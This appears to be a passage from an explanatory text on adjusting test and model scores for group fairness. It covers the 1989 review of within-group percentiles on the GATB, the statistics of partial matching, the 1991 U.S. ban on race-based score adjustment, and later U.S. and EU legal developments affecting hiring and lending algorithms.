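Reporting percentiles within each group is quantile mapping to a target distribution spread evenly between 0 and 100. An applicant in group s with score x receives the percentile 100 × F_s(x), where F_s(x) is the applicant's rank within the group, as a fraction from 0 to 1. The target's quantile function is Q(u) = 100u, so Q(F_s(x)) gives the same number. Offices referred people from the top of the list, so they would have referred the same people under any other shared target.

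The tables served as the reference sample, but they described workers who had taken the test in earlier studies, not the applicants for a particular job. The reviewers applied the method to workers in 72 jobs, using a cut-off that accepted half of the nonminority workers. In the median job, this cut-off accepted 55% of the minority workers.

Pooling different jobs also caused errors. In the review's example, four minority applicants for one job score 7, 12, 17 and 20, and two majority applicants score 18 and 22. For a second job, two minority applicants score 15 and 19, and four majority applicants score 19, 23, 25 and 25. The average gap is 6 points in each job but 7 points when the jobs are pooled, because most minority applicants applied for the job with lower scores. Adding 7 points to minority scores would therefore overcorrect in both jobs.

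The National Academies' *The VG-GATB Program* reports that 40 states had introduced the system in at least one local office by the time of the review. Its potential reach was large, with 1,800 local offices and 19.2 million applicants in the 1987 programme year, according to the National Academies' *The Public Employment Service*. Far fewer people received converted scores, because many offices tested only a small share of their applicants. An office that had organised its work around the test gave it to about 75% of its applicants.

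The Justice Department regarded the conversion as illegal discrimination and threatened to sue. In 1986 it and the Labor Department agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until a National Research Council committee had reviewed it.

### What the 1989 review found

The committee first asked how well the test predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* reports that in 72 studies with 6,290 black and 11,923 nonminority workers, the average correlation was 0.12 for black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for black workers was 0.03 or less.

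The test predicted poorly, and a single formula for everyone tended to overestimate black workers' ratings slightly, by about 0.05 standard deviations for low scorers and 0.18 for high scorers. The ratings may have been biased, since the committee cites evidence that supervisors rate people of their own race more highly. But it also cites an analysis of 53 studies in which the racial gap was about as large on objective measures of performance as on ratings.

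A study of 91 white and 45 black carpenters shows why the committee still favoured an adjustment. The researchers split both the test scores and the performance ratings into high and low:

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed the test | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Good workers among those who passed | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

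The test looks unfair to black carpenters in the first two rows and to white carpenters in the last. The same conflict between separation and sufficiency later divided people over COMPAS. The committee explained that this conflict can arise even when the test is unbiased. A weak test wrongly rejects many able people of any race who score low, and a group with a lower average score contains more such people.

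The committee then estimated how an adjustment would affect employers. It assumed that minority applicants scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average and that the test predicted equally well for both groups. Offices that referred 20% of majority applicants would refer only 4% of minority applicants if they used raw scores, but 20% if they used within-group percentiles. The adjustment would lower the correlation between score and performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 if the test overestimated black workers' performance. The committee considered a small drop trivial for an employer that hires one applicant in three, but more serious for one with 10 or 20 candidates for each opening.

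### A smaller adjustment for a better test

The committee also considered an adjustment that depends on how well the test predicts performance. Suppose two groups' average test scores differ by m standard deviations, the correlation r between score and performance is the same in both groups, and one formula predicts performance for everyone. Their average performance then differs by only rm standard deviations.

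A minority worker who performs as well as a given majority worker is therefore further above their own group's average performance, by rm. On average, this worker's test score is also further above their group's average, by r × rm. The gap in test scores between equally good workers is thus

m − r²m = (1 − r²)m.

If r is the correlation between test scores and job performance, adding 1 − r² times the gap between the groups' average scores to each minority score gives equally good workers the same average score in both groups. This is partial matching with θ = 1 − r², and it requires outcome data to estimate r. At a correlation of 0.3, which the committee took as typical of the GATB, the adjustment closes 91% of the gap. At 0.8 it would close only 36%, and a perfect test would need no adjustment.

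The committee recommended continuing to adjust scores. It slightly preferred within-group percentiles because they were simpler and gave almost the same results for as weak a predictor as the GATB. It also proposed that the Employment Service study a compromise that would refer everyone who qualified by either raw score or within-group percentile. In its example, an employer with two vacancies asks to see four people. The Service would refer three white applicants and one black applicant using raw scores, or one white applicant and three black applicants using percentiles. Under the combined rule, it would refer all six people who appear on either list, so nobody would lose a referral, but they would still compete for two jobs.

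The committee also called it deceptive that the Employment Service had not told applicants their percentiles came from different tables for different groups. It recommended reporting two numbers: the percentile with the group named, and the person's chance of performing better than average. A median black applicant would have a 40% chance and a median applicant from the "other" group a 50% chance. An employer that matches a model's score distributions across groups could similarly report the original probability beside the adjusted score.

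### The case for and against adjusting scores

The committee supported adjusting scores because ranking by raw score would exclude many able minority workers for a modest gain in predicted performance. The committee also thought it unfair for the test's errors to fall most heavily on groups that already bore the effects of discrimination.

Gottfredson objects that the committee focused on one kind of error and neglected the others. She recalculated the carpenters' results after adding about one standard deviation to every black carpenter's score. Fourteen of the 16 good black workers (88%) then pass, close to the rate for good white workers. But 17 of the 29 poor black workers (59%) also pass, compared with 45% of poor white workers. Only 14 of the 31 black carpenters who pass are good workers, compared with 60 of the 69 white carpenters who pass.

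She also argues that the adjustment helps the wrong people. Low scorers of every race suffer from the test's errors, but the adjustment raises the scores of all black and Hispanic applicants and no one else's. When offices refer people from the top of the list, the first to benefit are high scorers in those groups, not the low scorers whose wrongful rejection justified the change. In her view, the committee presented a political choice about racial preferences as a scientific conclusion.

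This last criticism is partly fair. The committee wrote that selection errors gave "scientific grounds" for adjusting minority scores, but a correlation cannot show which errors matter most. Elsewhere, the committee acknowledged that measurement alone could not settle the question. The two sides largely agreed on how the test behaved but disagreed about whether a small loss in predicted performance justified treating applicants differently by race.

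### The 1991 ban

Congress soon sided with the critics and banned score adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. According to Gottfredson, the committee's idea of fairness had entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. The sponsors of the next bill, who were already denying that it would impose quotas, agreed to the ban.

Subsection (l) of *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), as printed in the U.S. Code, is part of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. It prohibits anyone selecting or referring people for a job or promotion from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cut-offs, or otherwise changing the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

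The wording covers within-group percentiles, separate thresholds for each group, which are different cut-off scores, and partial matching, which adjusts scores even when θ is small. The subsection makes no exception for a good purpose. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) explains that employers may not use different test standards for different races, even for a legitimate business reason or as affirmative action, so the committee's main argument would not be a defence. Age and disability are not on the list, although other laws protect people on those grounds.

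Court decisions that Bent cites support this reading. In a 2001 case about Chicago firefighters, a federal appeals court said that equalising the average scores of racial groups, or adding ten points to every black candidate's score, would violate the ban. In 2006 another appeals court held that the city of Shreveport had used different cut-offs by separating civil service exam scores by race and sex. Courts have been more lenient about physical tests. In 2016 an appeals court accepted a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women because the two standards were equally demanding.

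### Whether the ban covers a model's score

Adjusting a conventional hiring test by race is therefore clearly illegal. It is less clear whether a score from a machine-learning model counts as an "employment related test", a phrase the subsection does not define. Bent treated this as a separate legal obstacle for group-aware algorithms and expected courts to face such questions soon.

Whether the ban covers a model's score may depend on what the model scores. If applicants complete an online assessment and a model marks it, the result is hard to distinguish from a test score. If the model reads CVs instead, an employer could argue that it is not a test because applicants perform no task. But its score is also used to rank applicants by predicted performance, and a court could easily extend the ban to it.

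Even if that argument succeeded, matching may still violate Title VII, which separately forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race or sex. A map that gives two people with the same original score different results because of their group appears to do that. The employer would have to show that the adjustment was lawful affirmative action. Ho and Xiang (2020) warn in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts are likely to see fairness methods this way, and that constitutional cases, particularly those on university admissions, increasingly reject fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose.

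*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that lawyers should ask whether taking account of race in building a model is discrimination at all before they look for an affirmative action defence. This argument can help a developer who uses group labels to find faulty training data or to compare models before choosing one. It helps much less with score matching, because score matching uses each applicant's group label to change that applicant's result.

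### Unequal effects and the pressure to correct them

Leaving a gap in scores between groups can also be illegal. Under disparate impact doctrine, an employer may be liable for a neutral practice that excludes one group more than another, even if it did not intend to discriminate. Under Title VII, the complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the complainant can win by identifying an alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

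Under 1978 federal guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, a selection procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. As a rule of thumb, a procedure has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. In the running example, 20% of group B and 60% of group A pass, a ratio of one third, so the employer would need a justification.

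Employers can therefore face legal risk whether or not they correct a gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

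It is safer to look for a better practice before scoring anyone. An employer can remove an irrelevant requirement, ask the vendor to correct biased training data, or choose a model that predicts equally well with a smaller gap. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) defends disparate-impact liability because it gives developers a reason to test for unequal results and make such changes. It distinguishes this liability from affirmative action. Kim and Eisler (2026) add that disparities are easier to detect in algorithms than in human decisions, because researchers can test an algorithm repeatedly under controlled conditions. By both arguments, measuring the gap between score distributions is useful even where matching them is illegal.

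### Federal and state changes in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, the president told agencies by executive order to give low priority to enforcing such liability. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules on unintentional discrimination in federally funded programmes.

The most important document for employers is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel dated 9 June 2026. The Office concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. In its view, disparate impact matters only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. The Office also says that tests and other selection procedures are presumed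 to be job-related, and that an employer needs only a rational business purpose to defend them.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. It also cannot repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue employers under them. If courts adopt the opinion's reasoning, however, employers will face less legal risk for a gap in selection rates and more for correcting it.

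The reasoning could also make group-blind methods unlawful, though they change scores without using a new applicant's group label. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A map designed to equalise the scores of racial groups has that purpose, whether or not it uses the label.

Some states have moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. Neither measure lifts the federal ban on adjusting test scores by group, so employers in these states have reason to reduce score gaps between groups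 but cannot safely do so by matching score distributions.

### Scores for loans

Lending law also restricts adjusting scores by group, although it has no equivalent of the ban on adjusting employment tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because of race, sex and several other characteristics. Its regulations generally forbid lenders to consider race or sex when assessing an application. Outside mortgages, they also limit when lenders can ask for this information, so many lenders lack the group labels that matching requires.

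In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer credit, proposed removing disparate impact, or liability for unequal effects, from these regulations. That would reduce the pressure on lenders to look for less discriminatory models, but it would not permit matching, because a separate rule bans treating applicants differently by group. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

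### European equality law and the matching dial

European Union law also distinguishes between different treatment (direct discrimination) and unequal effects (indirect discrimination). A company can justify a neutral practice that disadvantages one group if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify. But EU law permits positive action, meaning measures that compensate a group for existing disadvantages, and it has no general ban on adjusting test scores.

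The Court of Justice of the European Union has limited positive action in hiring. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the rule allowed an individual man's circumstances to override it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for less qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex.

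A matched ranking that automatically decides who gets an interview could fail on similar grounds. The employer's best defence would be that the original scores understated group B's ability, so the adjustment corrects the error without giving anyone a preference. This defence requires evidence that the scores are biased, and a difference between the groups' average scores is not enough.

Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann argue that partial matching can be adapted to legal requirements. The law prioritizes individual fairness in some situations and group fairness in others, and their parameter θ lets a decision maker choose a point between the two. They discuss credit, university admissions and insurance. Their argument suits European law better than American law, because a European court may consider how far the scores move when it judges whether a measure is proportionate, whereas the American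 ban on adjusting test scores by race covers even small adjustments.

But proportionality does not determine the value of θ. An employer that sets it to 0.5 has to explain why half of the gap deserves correction, which again requires estimating how much of the gap comes from bias. A moderate setting also does not help where the law forbids any difference in treatment. Under the 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, EU insurers may not charge individual men and women different premiums because of their sex. A map that gives a man and a woman with the same original risk score different premiums would conflict with that rule at any θ above zero.

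### Using sensitive data under the AI Act

Matching also requires the employer to hold group labels. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which companies may process only under strict conditions. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary rules apply to them.

In the original 2024 text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, Article 10(5) lets the provider of a high-risk system process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include tools for selecting job applicants. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention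 period has ended.

These conditions fit the offline stage of matching better than its use on new people. A vendor could use ethnicity data to measure a gap or fit a score map, then delete the data. But ordinary matching needs every new applicant's group label for as long as the employer uses the scores. Group-blind methods fit the conditions better because they need labels only for the reference sample.

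The original permission also covers only providers, so an employer that buys a model from a vendor could not rely on it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and to systems outside the high-risk class. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in 2026. Even a wider permission would cover only the use of the data. A company that lawfully uses ethnicity data to find a gap still has to justify, under equality law, giving different results to two people with the same original score.
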